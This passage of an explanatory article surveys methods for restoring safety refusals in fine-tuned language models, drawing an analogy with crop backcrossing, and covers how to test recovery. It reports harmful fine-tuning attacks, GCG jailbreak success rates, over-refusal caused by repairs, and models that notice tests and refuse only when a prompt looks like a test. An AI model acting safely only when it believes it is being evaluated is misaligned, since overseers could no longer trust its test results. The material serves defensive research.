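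In the first step, the developer switches the patch off and trains the model's own weights on a small batch of harmful answers and a batch of ordinary tasks. This makes the model slightly less safe, as training on a customer's data might. In the second step, the developer freezes those weights, switches the patch on and trains only the patch. Its training data pair harmful requests with the refusal "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request" and ordinary tasks with their correct answers. The two steps then repeat, so the patch has to work on a model that becomes steadily less safe.

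Li and colleagues used 5,000 harmful examples and 5,000 ordinary ones, and passed through them ten times. They trained one patch for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one for Qwen3.5-9B, and added it at full strength to every fine-tuned version of that model. They had fine-tuned these versions on other datasets, changing all the weights. These are the safety rates after fine-tuning on harmful data alone:

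| Repair | Llama: 100 examples | 500 | 1,000 | Qwen: 100 examples | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 10% | 11% | 3% | 5% | 2% |
| RESTA | 99% | 15% | 8% | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| EnchTable | 100% | 16% | 10% | 10% | 21% | 4% |
| Safe LoRA | 18% | 8% | 23% | 4% | 53% | 38% |
| Safe Delta | 18% | 12% | 15% | 44% | 15% | 21% |
| OneShot | 100% | 67% | 13% | 36% | 53% | 2% |
| TRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

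(The three sets of examples come from different sources, so they differ in more than size. OneShot briefly retrains the model on a single safety example.)

TRACE succeeded on every dataset, while the older methods sometimes succeeded on one and failed almost completely on the next. In models fine-tuned only on harmless tasks, it changed task accuracy by no more than half a percentage point. It also worked when customers trained for longer, with a safety rate of at least 98.7% across runs of 5 to 30 passes through the harmful data.

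The results were closer when the training data mixed harmful examples with a useful task. Safe LoRA and Safe Delta, which both edit the fine-tuning update, did much better here:

| Model and task | Safety rate: no repair | Safe LoRA | Safe Delta | TRACE | Task accuracy: no repair | Safe LoRA | Safe Delta | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, summaries | 11% | 83% | 98% | 100% | 47% | 8% | 37% | 47% |
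| Llama, database queries | 20% | 93% | 98% | 98% | 76% | 49% | 69% | 77% |
| Llama, maths | 12% | 92% | 98% | 100% | 40% | 33% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen, summaries | 2% | 86% | 100% | 98% | 50% | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| Qwen, database queries | 4% | 68% | 100% | 94% | 77% | 90% | 61% | 78% |
| Qwen, maths | 1% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 67% | 78% | 57% |

Safe Delta matched or beat TRACE's safety rate on four of the six datasets, but usually with lower accuracy, especially on Llama's maths, where almost none of the skill remained. On Qwen's maths, though, it was just as safe as TRACE and 21 percentage points more accurate. This result is a clear exception to Li and colleagues' claim that TRACE consistently offers the best combination of safety and usefulness.

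Fine-tuning appears to have damaged some of Qwen's existing mathematical ability, which the older methods seem to have partly recovered. If so, returning towards the aligned model has an advantage over TRACE, which keeps the fine-tuned model's performance on its task almost unchanged. That is desirable only if fine-tuning improved that performance.

In the TRACE experiments, every model tested for safety had been fine-tuned on data that included harmful examples. For models fine-tuned only on harmless data, the results include task accuracy but no safety rates. Harmless data should cause milder damage that is easier to repair, but these experiments do not show that TRACE repairs it.

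The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. The table's safety rates come from classifiers built to detect unsafe responses. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge instead, the model fine-tuned on 500 harmful examples was scored as refusing 58% of harmful requests before repair and 96% after TRACE. This is still a large gain, but much smaller than a rise from 10% to 100%.

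### Why a trained patch can cost less

RESTA's vector comes from harmful training alone, so nothing in the training discourages changes that damage other skills. In the example with two weights, adding *v* lowers the first weight by 0.02 for every 0.10 it raises the second, and changing λ scales both effects by the same factor. A patch trained on both refusals and tasks could learn the values (0, 0.08), which restore the second weight without changing the first.

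The same reasoning works when every weight affects both goals. For a small patch *p*, let *a* list how much a small increase in each weight strengthens refusals, and let *b* do the same for the task. The patch then improves refusals by about *a* · *p* and the task by about *b* · *p*, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The developer can choose

*p* = *a* − ((*a* · *b*)/(*b* · *b*)) *b*

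which is *a* with its overlap with *b* removed. For this patch, *b* · *p* is zero, while *a* · *p* is positive unless *a* and *b* lie along the same line. If *a* is (1, 2) and *b* is (2, 1), the patch is (−0.6, 1.2). It changes the task by 2 × (−0.6) + 1 × 1.2, or 0, and improves refusals by 1 × (−0.6) + 2 × 1.2, or 1.8.

This holds only for small changes and a single task. Each further task adds another list to avoid, but a model with billions of weights still has many directions left. TRACE's training penalises errors on refusals and tasks together, which pushes the patch towards changes of this kind without calculating them explicitly. The developer does not have the customers' data, so the method also relies on the ordinary tasks being similar enough to the customers' tasks to protect them.

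Li and colleagues removed parts of the training to see which ones mattered. They measured general ability with MMLU, where random guessing scores about 25%.

| Version of the patch | Safety rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.6% | 68.3% |
| Trained only on the aligned model | 16.0% | 65.9% |
| Trained only on the final, least safe model | 9.0% | 66.4% |
| No ordinary tasks when training the patch | 5.1% | 24.7% |
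| No ordinary tasks when making the model less safe | 2.9% | 24.7% |
| Full TRACE | 100% | 68.0% |

Without ordinary tasks in both steps, the patched model kept repeating the same few tokens. A patch trained with those tasks on only one version of the model preserved most of the model's general ability but hardly improved its safety. Training the patch on a changing model therefore seems to make it work on fine-tuned models it was not trained on.

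The most direct evidence against RESTA's trade-off came from replacing its vector with TRACE's patch in RESTA's formula. At the strongest setting, this raised the safety rate from 74.4% to 97.8% and the harmless model's accuracy from 6.3% to 46.3%. The steep loss of accuracy therefore came mostly from RESTA's vector and was not an unavoidable result of adding a patch.

A curve of safety against accuracy shows what one method achieved at the tested strengths. Other methods may do better, because they can reach weights that the first method never tries. Establishing a general limit requires showing that no possible weights do better. The earlier calculation for contradictory instructions shows this, but the curves for RESTA and for the filters that Ponkshe and colleagues tested do not. TRACE's success on three tasks also does not guarantee that training will always find a good combination.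 Plaut trained tool-using agents for safety and helpfulness together and still found a trade-off.

TRACE's Llama patch took about 21 minutes to prepare, compared with 2 minutes 20 seconds for RESTA's vector. Adding the patch to a customer's model then took 0.41 seconds, compared with 6.7 seconds for RESTA and 430 seconds for EnchTable. On these figures, TRACE takes less total computing time than EnchTable after three models, and less than RESTA after about 175.

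### Retraining on a few safety examples

A developer with only one model to repair can train it again. Guo and colleagues did this with the Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 models that had lost their refusals after harmless fine-tuning. Ten safety examples reversed the effect of 100 Alpaca examples and brought the rate of unsafe answers down to 0%. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

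So little data could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful. This fits the earlier evidence that fine-tuned models still recognise such requests. Guo and colleagues found further support by making each response begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. This reduced unsafe answers from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with about 10,000. The result shows how much of the damage lay in the choice between refusing and answering, although starting every answer with an apology would be a poor repair in practice.

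They say that retraining had a minimal effect on other abilities. After the 5,000-example fine-tuning and the 50-example repair, most benchmark scores stayed level or improved. But on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the score of the fully fine-tuned Llama with about 10,000 extra safety examples fell by 10.6 percentage points, and the corresponding Qwen model's score fell by 13.0. Full fine-tuning had already reduced the Llama models' MMLU scores to about 30%, so those scores could not fall much further. The LoRA versions are better evidence that the repair does little harm to other abilities, since they still had most of their abilities and no score fell by more than 0.7 points.

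Retraining on even less data can do more damage. Aliev and colleagues applied OneShot, which retrains on a single safety example, to twelve fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-3-8B. The average rate of harmful responses fell from 22.4% to 0.7%, but average task accuracy also fell, from 69.3% to 54.0%. Accuracy barely changed on BoolQ and PIQA, but fell from 86.6% to 18.8% on a set of science questions and from 54.9% to 16.4% on OpenHermes. Average accuracy fell less in Qwen2-7B, from 73.0% to 66.6%.

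OneShot did less damage in the TRACE experiments, where only one of the twelve fine-tuned models lost much accuracy (Llama fell from 81% to 19% on database queries), but it was also much less effective, as the earlier table shows. A short repair seems to work better when fine-tuning has only weakened refusals than when harmful examples have taught the model to comply.

The training method matters as well. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B unsafe with six fine-tuning methods, then tried to repair each resulting model with the same six. Four of the methods train a model to imitate example answers. The other two, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and ORPO, train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and ORPO also trains it to imitate the better ones. They tested the models on 1,900 unsafe questions and took the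 majority verdict of three judges.

ORPO was the most effective way to make the models unsafe, and DPO was generally the best way to repair them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that imitation works well for teaching a narrow habit such as compliance, but that a model trained this way to be safe tends to copy the wording of safe answers instead of learning what they have in common. However, DPO noticeably reduced Llama's general ability, while Gemma's stayed fairly stable. It was also less effective than other methods at repairing models made unsafe with LoRA or a memory-saving version of it.

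Most of the attacks failed to make Gemma unsafe, and "repairing" the versions that were still safe with LoRA or ORPO increased their unsafe answers. A developer should therefore check that a model has lost safety before retraining it. The choice of data also mattered, since one collection of safety examples worked clearly better than another.

Zhang and colleagues also alternated attack and repair on Llama for five rounds, using ORPO each time. General ability declined modestly. Both the attacks and the repairs gradually became less effective, and each repaired model tended to be somewhat less safe than the one before. Further backcrosses, by contrast, bring a plant closer to the recurrent parent. A developer who expects several rounds of fine-tuning should keep the original aligned model and start each round from it where possible.

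### Transferring the refusal direction

Subtracting a model's average internal activity for harmless requests from its average for harmful ones gives a list of numbers called the refusal direction. Adding this direction to the model's activity makes refusal more likely. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take the direction from the aligned model and build it into the fine-tuned model's weights. Their method, SPECTRA, changes a weight matrix *W* to

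*W*′ = *W* + α*rr*ᵀΠ*W*

where *r* is the refusal direction, α sets the strength and Π keeps only the part of the matrix's output that is most active on harmful requests. If the matrix would normally produce the output *h*, it now produces *h* + α(*r*ᵀΠ*h*)*r*. The added push towards refusal is large when *h* resembles the outputs for harmful requests and should be close to zero otherwise.

Adding a direction from the aligned model is the closest of these repairs to a backcross, because the aligned model is the recurrent parent. In one test on a medical version of Llama-2, the aligned model's direction worked much better than the fine-tuned model's own. GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply, succeeded 31% of the time before the repair, 4% after adding the aligned model's direction, and 25% after adding the fine-tuned model's.

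The results of the full method varied widely between models:

| Fine-tuned model | Harmful answers in its own field: before | After | GCG success: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 28.8% | 11.6% | 31% | 6% |
| Llama-2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | 66% | 43% |
| Llama-2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | 62% | 47% |
| Gemma-2, medical | 20.0% | 5.4% | 36% | 0% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | 66% | 1% |

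Most task scores changed by three points or less. The financial version of Gemma-2 lost the most, falling from 91% to 86% on BoolQ. SPECTRA needs no further training, but Chhabra and colleagues had to choose its strength and the size of the part it affects separately for each model, so a company could not apply it unchanged to every customer's model.

### Learning to translate adapters

Public websites offer many LoRA adapters for fields such as medicine and law, often without the data used to train them. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained a system, NeWTral, to turn an unsafe adapter into a safer one by reading and changing its weights. They made pairs of adapters, one trained only on material from a field and the other on the same material plus safety examples. NeWTral learned to predict the second from the first.

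NeWTral combines two networks. A cautious one makes small changes and preserves expertise, while an aggressive one makes large changes and tends to turn every adapter into much the same general assistant. A third network sets how much of each to use for every matrix. Across seven models with up to 72 billion weights, NeWTral reduced the share of harmful requests that succeeded from about 70% to 13%. The repaired models lost an average of 3.7 percentage points of accuracy in their fields, compared with 23.0 when the aggressive network was used alone.

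NeWTral did less well on 14 adapters published by other people. The share of harmful, coherent answers fell from 49.2% to 34.9%, and two adapters did not improve. The main experiments also started from models with no safety training, so there was no aligned model to recover. NeWTral was meant to supply the refusals that a more careful publisher would have included.

Arazzi and colleagues argue that no fixed correction can repair every adapter. For each field, they measured the weight difference between the unsafe adapter and its safe partner. These differences were almost at right angles to each other, with an average cosine of 0.028 between pairs of fields. Yet TRACE repaired very different fine-tuned models with one patch.

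Both findings can be true. The low cosine shows that separate training runs made models safe through different weight changes, but many sets of changes may produce the same refusals, so a patch does not need to match the changes from any particular run. TRACE also started from aligned models, whose existing refusals it could strengthen. The low cosine counts against methods that rely on finding one common safety direction by comparing pairs of adapters, but it does not rule out training one patch that works for all of them.

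### Leaving the weights alone

HyperSafe avoids damaging a skill by leaving the fine-tuned model unchanged. Aliev and colleagues attach a small side network that reads the model's internal activity and gives each request a score from 0 to 1. The system refuses requests that score above 0.5, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual. This is like protecting a susceptible crop with a fungicide instead of breeding resistance into it.

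Each model needs a side network suited to it. Training each one separately would take time, so they trained a generator network to produce them. The generator takes a model's average internal activity on 50 prompts from the model's field and outputs the side network's weights in one step. They trained the generator on models fine-tuned on 18 datasets and tested it on models fine-tuned on four others, and did this three times with different datasets held out.

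After the repair, fewer than 1% of harmful requests produced a harmful response for all 12 held-out datasets and both base models, down from averages of between 19% and 31%. Task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% in LLaMA-3-8B and from 73.0% to 72.8% in Qwen2-7B. The largest individual losses, of about 3.5 points, were in LLaMA-3's classification of news articles and its answers to Dolly's instructions.

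The side network increases the number of weights by 3% to 4%. Its main weakness is that anyone who obtains the fine-tuned weights can run them without it, so it suits a company that keeps its models on its own servers. TRACE's developers similarly expect customers to use the repaired model without receiving its weights or the patch.

### The risk of refusing too much

Any repair that makes refusals more likely risks over-refusal. For example, the repaired model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process on a computer, a routine question that sounds violent. Task accuracy would reveal this problem only if the task included such questions.

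Chhabra and colleagues tested most directly for false refusals, using 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. SPECTRA changed the false refusal rate by between −0.8 and +1.3 percentage points across the five models. SafeMERGE raised it by an average of 15.0 points on the same models. An older method, which adds the refusal direction to the model's activity on every request, raised it by 94.0 points. These comparisons may favour SPECTRA because its developers tuned its settings themselves. Alpaca also contains few harmless requests that sound harmful.

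HyperSafe can block harmless requests if its training is incomplete. In an experiment with four datasets, omitting one source of harmless examples from the generator's training reduced average task accuracy from 61.6% to 48.9%, because the side network refused too often. Using 10 prompts instead of 50 to describe the fine-tuned model also lowered accuracy.

TRACE teaches the same refusal sentence for every harmful request, so the patch is not trained to help with the safe part of a mixed request. Its high task accuracy and nearly unchanged MMLU score rule out widespread refusal of ordinary questions, but Li and colleagues leave ambiguous requests to future work. Guo and colleagues report no test of over-refusal after their retraining, so the 10 and 50 examples may have made the model refuse more often than the aligned model did.

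## Measuring whether the original has been recovered

Breeders can measure how much of the recurrent parent's genome a new line contains, but they still grow the line in a field before they sell it. Lübberstedt, Beavis and Suza's textbook chapter *Marker Assisted Backcrossing* describes the goal as a line "as good as the recurrent parent for all other important traits". A percentage can't show whether a line meets that goal, because two lines with equal amounts of donor DNA may have it in different places.

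### From a genome percentage to a field trial

Peng and colleagues limited donor DNA in their simulated maize hybrid to 120 cM across 15 new genes, on the assumption that a hybrid within this limit would very probably yield as much as the original. At the limit, the hybrid has about 96.66% of the original genome, counting both chromosome sets (3,576 cM in total). Divided evenly among the 15 genes, the limit requires 99.78% recovery for each. A line with one new gene and 97% recovery would use up nearly the whole 120 cM by itself.

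A hybrid that meets this threshold might still yield less than the original, so breeders make several versions and compare them in yield trials. Sun and Mumm (2015) simulated this last step in *Parameters for success in version testing*, a later paper in the same series. They assumed that yield depended on 500 genes in 100 clusters scattered across the genome, and accepted a version if its yield was within 3% of the original's. A maize hybrid has two parent lines, so a breeder with three versions of each parent can make nine hybrids, and one with five of each can make 25. The table gives the chance that at least one hybrid is acceptable.

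| Donor DNA left in the hybrid | Genome recovered | 9 hybrids tested | 16 hybrids | 25 hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 cM | 96.6% | 88.8% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| 180 cM | 95.0% | 87.1% | 92.6% | 95.2% |

Leaving 50% more donor DNA reduced the chance of success by less than two percentage points, while testing 25 hybrids instead of nine raised it by about eight. Within this range, the location of the leftover DNA mattered more than the amount.

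Sun and Mumm also tried to reduce the number of field trials by ranking the parent lines by their genes. With five versions of one parent and four of the other, testing all 20 hybrids succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 93.1% for testing only the nine hybrids from the top three versions of each parent. However, the simulation used the true effect of every gene, which a real breeder would not know.

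*Rapid and Targeted Introgression of Genes into Popular Wheat Cultivars* gives a real example. Breeders moved *Yr15*, a gene for resistance to the fungal disease stripe rust, into a wheat variety named Zak. They made one line with markers and two backcrosses, and compared it with another that had four backcrosses but no marker selection on the rest of the genome.

| | Zak | Line made with markers | Line made without markers |
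|---|---|---|---|
| Zak's share of the genome | 100% | 97% | 82% |
| Zak's share of the chromosome with *Yr15* | 100% | 96.5% | 21% |
| Average yield at 17 locations (bushels per acre) | 51.7 | 51.0 | 50.3 |
| Rust score (0–9, lower is better) | 5–8 | 2 | 2 |

The line made without markers had lost most of Zak's version of one chromosome, yet its average yield was only 2.7% below Zak's. Both lines would have passed Sun and Mumm's 3% test. But in the wetter places where farmers usually grew Zak, the line made with markers yielded 4% more than Zak and 9% more than the line made without them, so the line made without markers yielded almost 5% less than Zak there.

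Zak's susceptibility to rust may have reduced its yield in these places, so the comparison with Zak combines the benefit of the new gene with any damage from other donor DNA. Comparing the two resistant lines is a better test of the damage. The line made with markers also differed from Zak in more than rust resistance. Its grain was 28% harder, although still within the normal range for this type of wheat.

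In *Genomics-informed elucidation of trait-phenotype relationships and MABB approaches*, Shikari, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a rice programme that accepted much lower percentages. They moved two genes for resistance to rice blast, a fungal disease, into Mushk Budji, a traditional aromatic rice from Kashmir. Eight of the new lines had between 84% and 91% recovery when tested with 1,502 markers. In trials at five locations, all the new lines yielded at least about as much as Mushk Budji, and five had higher average yields. The lines tested in a field with heavy blast scored 0 to 2 for disease on a nine-point scale, compared with 7 to 9 for the original.

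The line with the highest recovery, 90.95%, still had a donor's version of the gene for red grain, whereas Mushk Budji's grain is white. A line with 84.6% recovery ranked above Mushk Budji for yield and stability across the five locations, while one with 86.5% ranked last among the new lines. The last-ranked line had a long donor segment around its resistance gene and donor versions of two genes for cold tolerance.

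The percentages also depended on how Shikari and colleagues measured them. One line scored 84.0% with the markers and 89.9% when they compared 15,463 positions by sequencing. Another rose only from 88.3% to 89.2%, so the ranking of the two lines reversed. Much of the programme's success probably came from selecting the plants by aroma, grain shape and flowering time, which removed the donor DNA that mattered most to growers and buyers.

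### Why closeness in weights is weaker evidence

The distance between a repaired model's weights and the aligned model's is an even worse measure of recovery than a genome percentage, because a tiny change in the weights can ruin a model and a much larger one may have no effect.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few weights to zero in several language models. In OLMo-1B, which has over a billion weights, this multiplied perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 3,663. The model's accuracy on a set of multiple-choice science questions fell from 61% to 27%, barely better than guessing. Earlier researchers had found these weights by tracing unusually large values in the models' internal activity. In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues instead chose weights by size alone, and setting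 them to zero had no measurable effect.

Moving closer to the aligned model does not always make a model safer. *Localizing Safety Alignment* reports six searches in which the researchers copied blocks of weights, one at a time, from a safety-trained model into its unaligned base model. Every added block brought the weights closer to the safety-trained model's, but in five of the six searches some additions reduced the number of refusals. Some partial sets of blocks also worked better than the full set.

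Comparing a model's internal activity can be misleading too. Guo and colleagues found that the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers of Llama-3.1 after harmless fine-tuning, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and reached a higher level. A developer who looked only for the refusal signal might conclude the model was still safe.

### Matching the original's losses

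Another approach is to compare how well the original and repaired models predict the same texts. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, did this to check a repair method. The method changes a LoRA adapter to increase the model's loss (its prediction error) on harmful examples while keeping its loss on ordinary tasks almost unchanged. The basic step is

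Δθ = *H*⁻¹*g*

where *g* is the direction that raises the harmful loss fastest and *H* describes how sharply the loss on ordinary tasks curves in each direction. Suppose two directions raise the harmful loss equally fast, but the ordinary loss curves 100 times more sharply in the first. The step is then 100 times smaller in the first direction, which protects the ordinary tasks.

Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the Dolly instructions, then applied three rounds of this repair. They calculated the original and repaired models' losses on each example, then the correlation, *r*, between the two sets of losses. An *r* of 1 means the paired losses lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.996 on harmful examples and 0.460 on Dolly.

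The correlation of 0.996 on harmful prompts is weak evidence of recovery, because it was already 0.994 before the repair, when the fine-tuned model gave harmful responses to 24.7% of test requests. After the repair, that rate was 1.5%.

One reason is that *r* stays the same when every loss changes by the same amount. Suppose the original model's losses on three harmful texts are 8, 9 and 10, and fine-tuning reduces them to 5, 6 and 7. The model now assigns each text a much higher probability, but *r* is exactly 1. Another is that loss measures how well a model predicts text that someone else wrote, which may differ from what the model would write when asked. Finally, the 0.996 came from the harmful examples that Bach and colleagues had used in the repair, so it is not evidence about new ones.

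The low correlation on Dolly is not necessarily a failure, because fine-tuning was supposed to change how the model handled these instructions. Fine-tuning reduced the average loss there from 3.6 to 1.2, and the repaired model kept most of that improvement, with a loss of 1.4.

Their behavioural tests are more informative. The tests used 382 harmful requests from AdvBench, whereas the harmful examples for the repair came from HEx-PHI. The table also gives accuracy on maths word problems.

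| Model | Harmful responses: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Maths: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 25.5% | 3.0% | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 24.7% | 1.5% | 76.4% | 60.2% | 75.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 20.1% | 19.6% | 22.1% |

By these measures, all three models recovered most of what they had lost. But Llama-3.1's score for detecting toxic text, which had fallen from 53.3% to 44.9%, rose only to 46.0%. Bach and colleagues did not report a test of over-refusal.

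### What a behavioural test should cover

A backcrossed line should match the recurrent parent in everything except the new trait, where it should match the donor. A repaired model likewise needs a different standard for each kind of behaviour.

| What to test | Model to compare it with | Problem it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New harmful requests | Aligned | Missing refusals |
| Each category of harm separately | Aligned | A weakness that the average hides |
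| Harmless requests, including some that sound harmful | Aligned | Over-refusal |
| The new skill | Fine-tuned | Skill lost in the repair |
| General knowledge, reasoning and writing | Aligned and fine-tuned | Wider damage |

The developer should test the model on harmful requests not used to make the repair or to choose between candidates, since the best-scoring candidate often owes part of its score to luck. Each category should be tested separately because a model might recover its refusals of malware requests but still help with fraud.

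A repair that restores refusals can also make a model too cautious. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copying one large group of weights (the feed-forward layers) from a safety-trained reasoning model restored refusals on 19 of 30 harmful requests, but also caused refusals on 11 of 30 harmless ones. Copying the attention weights caused no refusals on the harmless requests but restored only five on the harmful ones.

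Tests of general ability should include writing as well as multiple-choice questions, because choosing the most probable of four fixed answers is much easier than producing readable text. When Subramanian and colleagues set the critical weights to zero in OLMo-7B, its perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but its accuracy on the science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

### How much a clean result proves

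Suppose a repaired model refuses all the harmful requests in a test. If its real failure rate on requests of this kind is *p*, and the requests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same as a breeder's chance of finding no suitable plant among *n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with this result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

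(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in 300 requests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, there would be no failures in 300 requests only 4.9% of the time. To show a rate below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

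The repaired Llama-2 in the curvature-aware experiments gave no harmful responses to 382 requests, so its failure rate on requests like those in AdvBench is probably below 0.8%. The result doesn't limit the failure rate on other kinds of request, such as those in another language or spread over a long conversation.

The limit is also much weaker within each category, because HEx-PHI has only 30 requests in each of its 11 categories. A model that refused all 330 would have an overall failure rate below about 0.9%, but its rate in any one category could be nearly 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% in every category would take about 3,300 requests.

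Very small tests can't rule out a high failure rate. *Localizing Safety Alignment* used only five harmless requests in one of its over-refusal tests for the second pair of models, and the model with the transplanted feed-forward weights answered all five. The approximation 3/*n* is too rough for so few requests, but the exact formula puts the upper limit on the refusal rate at 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. A model that refused 45% of such requests would still pass this test 5% of the time.

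Similar requests provide less information than different ones. If a developer writes 30 harmful requests and words each one ten ways, the test has 300 prompts but may provide little more information than 30 would. The limit would then be closer to 10% than to 1%.

To show that a repaired model is as safe as the original, a developer also has to compare two uncertain rates. The repaired Llama-3.1 gave harmful responses to 3.0% of requests and the original to 1.4%, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. If the two results are treated as independent samples of 382 requests, the margin of error on that difference is about 2.1 points. The repaired model could therefore be anywhere from slightly safer than the original to nearly four points worse. If both rates were around 2%, reducing the margin to one point would take about 1,500 requests for each model. Sun and Mumm set their 3% limit on lost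 yield before comparing hybrids, and a developer should likewise decide in advance how large a loss of safety is acceptable.

### Safety that covers only the first words

A model may begin a reply with a refusal but be less cautious in the rest of it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared a safety-trained Llama model with its base model on harmful requests, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next word. The divergence was about 1.8 at the start of the replies but only about 0.5 later on, so safety training had mostly changed how the replies began.

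They attribute this to how language models learn. Training strongly changes the first words of a reply because those words influence all the later ones, but the training signal for later words is weaker.

The curvature-aware repair recovered much less safety when a reply did not open with a refusal. On ordinary harmful requests, it removed 93% of the increase in Llama-3.1's harmful responses caused by fine-tuning. When the reply opened differently, the harmful response rate was 47.4% for the original model, 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after the repair, so the repair removed only about half of the increase.

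A developer who counts opening apologies would miss this difference. The judge should read the complete reply, and the test should include long conversations in which a harmful request comes up late. The developer should also give the aligned model the same test, because its own safety may be just as shallow.

### Models that suspect a test

Trial plots can mislead breeders, for example if the soil at a research station is better than a typical farmer's, so breeders test new lines in several places. Tests of language models can also mislead for a reason that doesn't apply to wheat. A model may pick up signs that a prompt comes from a test and refuse a request that it would answer in normal use.

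It is hard to tell in advance which models will do this. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examined 11 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and found no simple relationship between a model's size and its awareness of being tested, although earlier work had suggested that this awareness grows steadily with size. The awareness was also represented at different depths in the network in models of different sizes. A developer therefore can't assume that a small model is unaware of a test.

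Test awareness could make the repaired model look as safe as the aligned one when it isn't. If the aligned model refuses harmful requests in general and the repaired one refuses them only when they look like test questions, both will get the same score. A short, openly harmful request with no context is easy to recognise as a test question. Developers can make the test harder to recognise by placing harmful requests within realistic tasks, and they can check samples of the model's replies after release. Neither step guarantees that the model behaves the same way everywhere, and adding more easily recognised prompts doesn't help.

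### When the original is no longer the best standard

A perfect recovery would also bring back the original's faults. If the original model gives harmful responses to 1.4% of harmful requests, a perfect copy will give about 14,000 harmful responses per million such requests. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm those responses could cause, so the developer needs an absolute limit on harmful responses as well as a comparison with the original.

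Breeders treat the recurrent parent's yield as a minimum, and the breeders of Mushk Budji were pleased to exceed it. They try to match the parent's aroma and grain shape because buyers pay extra for those qualities. For a repaired model, the original's safety rate is a sensible minimum and its over-refusal rate a sensible maximum. Some repairs have made models safer than they were before fine-tuning, and a developer has no reason to undo that improvement if the model still answers harmless requests.

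The original may also be out of date by the time the work is finished. Lübberstedt and colleagues warn that varieties of major crops may stay competitive for only a couple of years, so a breeder can finish adding a gene to a variety that farmers no longer want.

Breeders can shorten the next programme by using the finished line as the donor for a newer variety. The line already has the gene with little linkage drag, and it may be closely related to the new variety. In simulations by Peng and colleagues, a programme needed five backcrosses to reach the target with an unrelated donor, but four with a donor at least 80% genetically similar to the recurrent parent. With a different selection schedule, it needed only three when the donor was at least 86% similar.

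Repairing a model is much faster. The curvature-aware method took about seven minutes per round on one graphics processor, or roughly 21 minutes for the three rounds. The aligned model is therefore unlikely to become outdated during the repair, but a better one may appear while customers are still using the repaired version.

The developer usually can't transfer the old update to the new model the way a breeder transfers a gene, because the new model's matrices may have different sizes or its internal features may be arranged differently. A developer who has kept the training data can instead teach the new model the skill from scratch. This may weaken the new model's refusals too, so the new model needs its own repair and tests. The old test requests may no longer be suitable, because some of them may be in the new model's training data.
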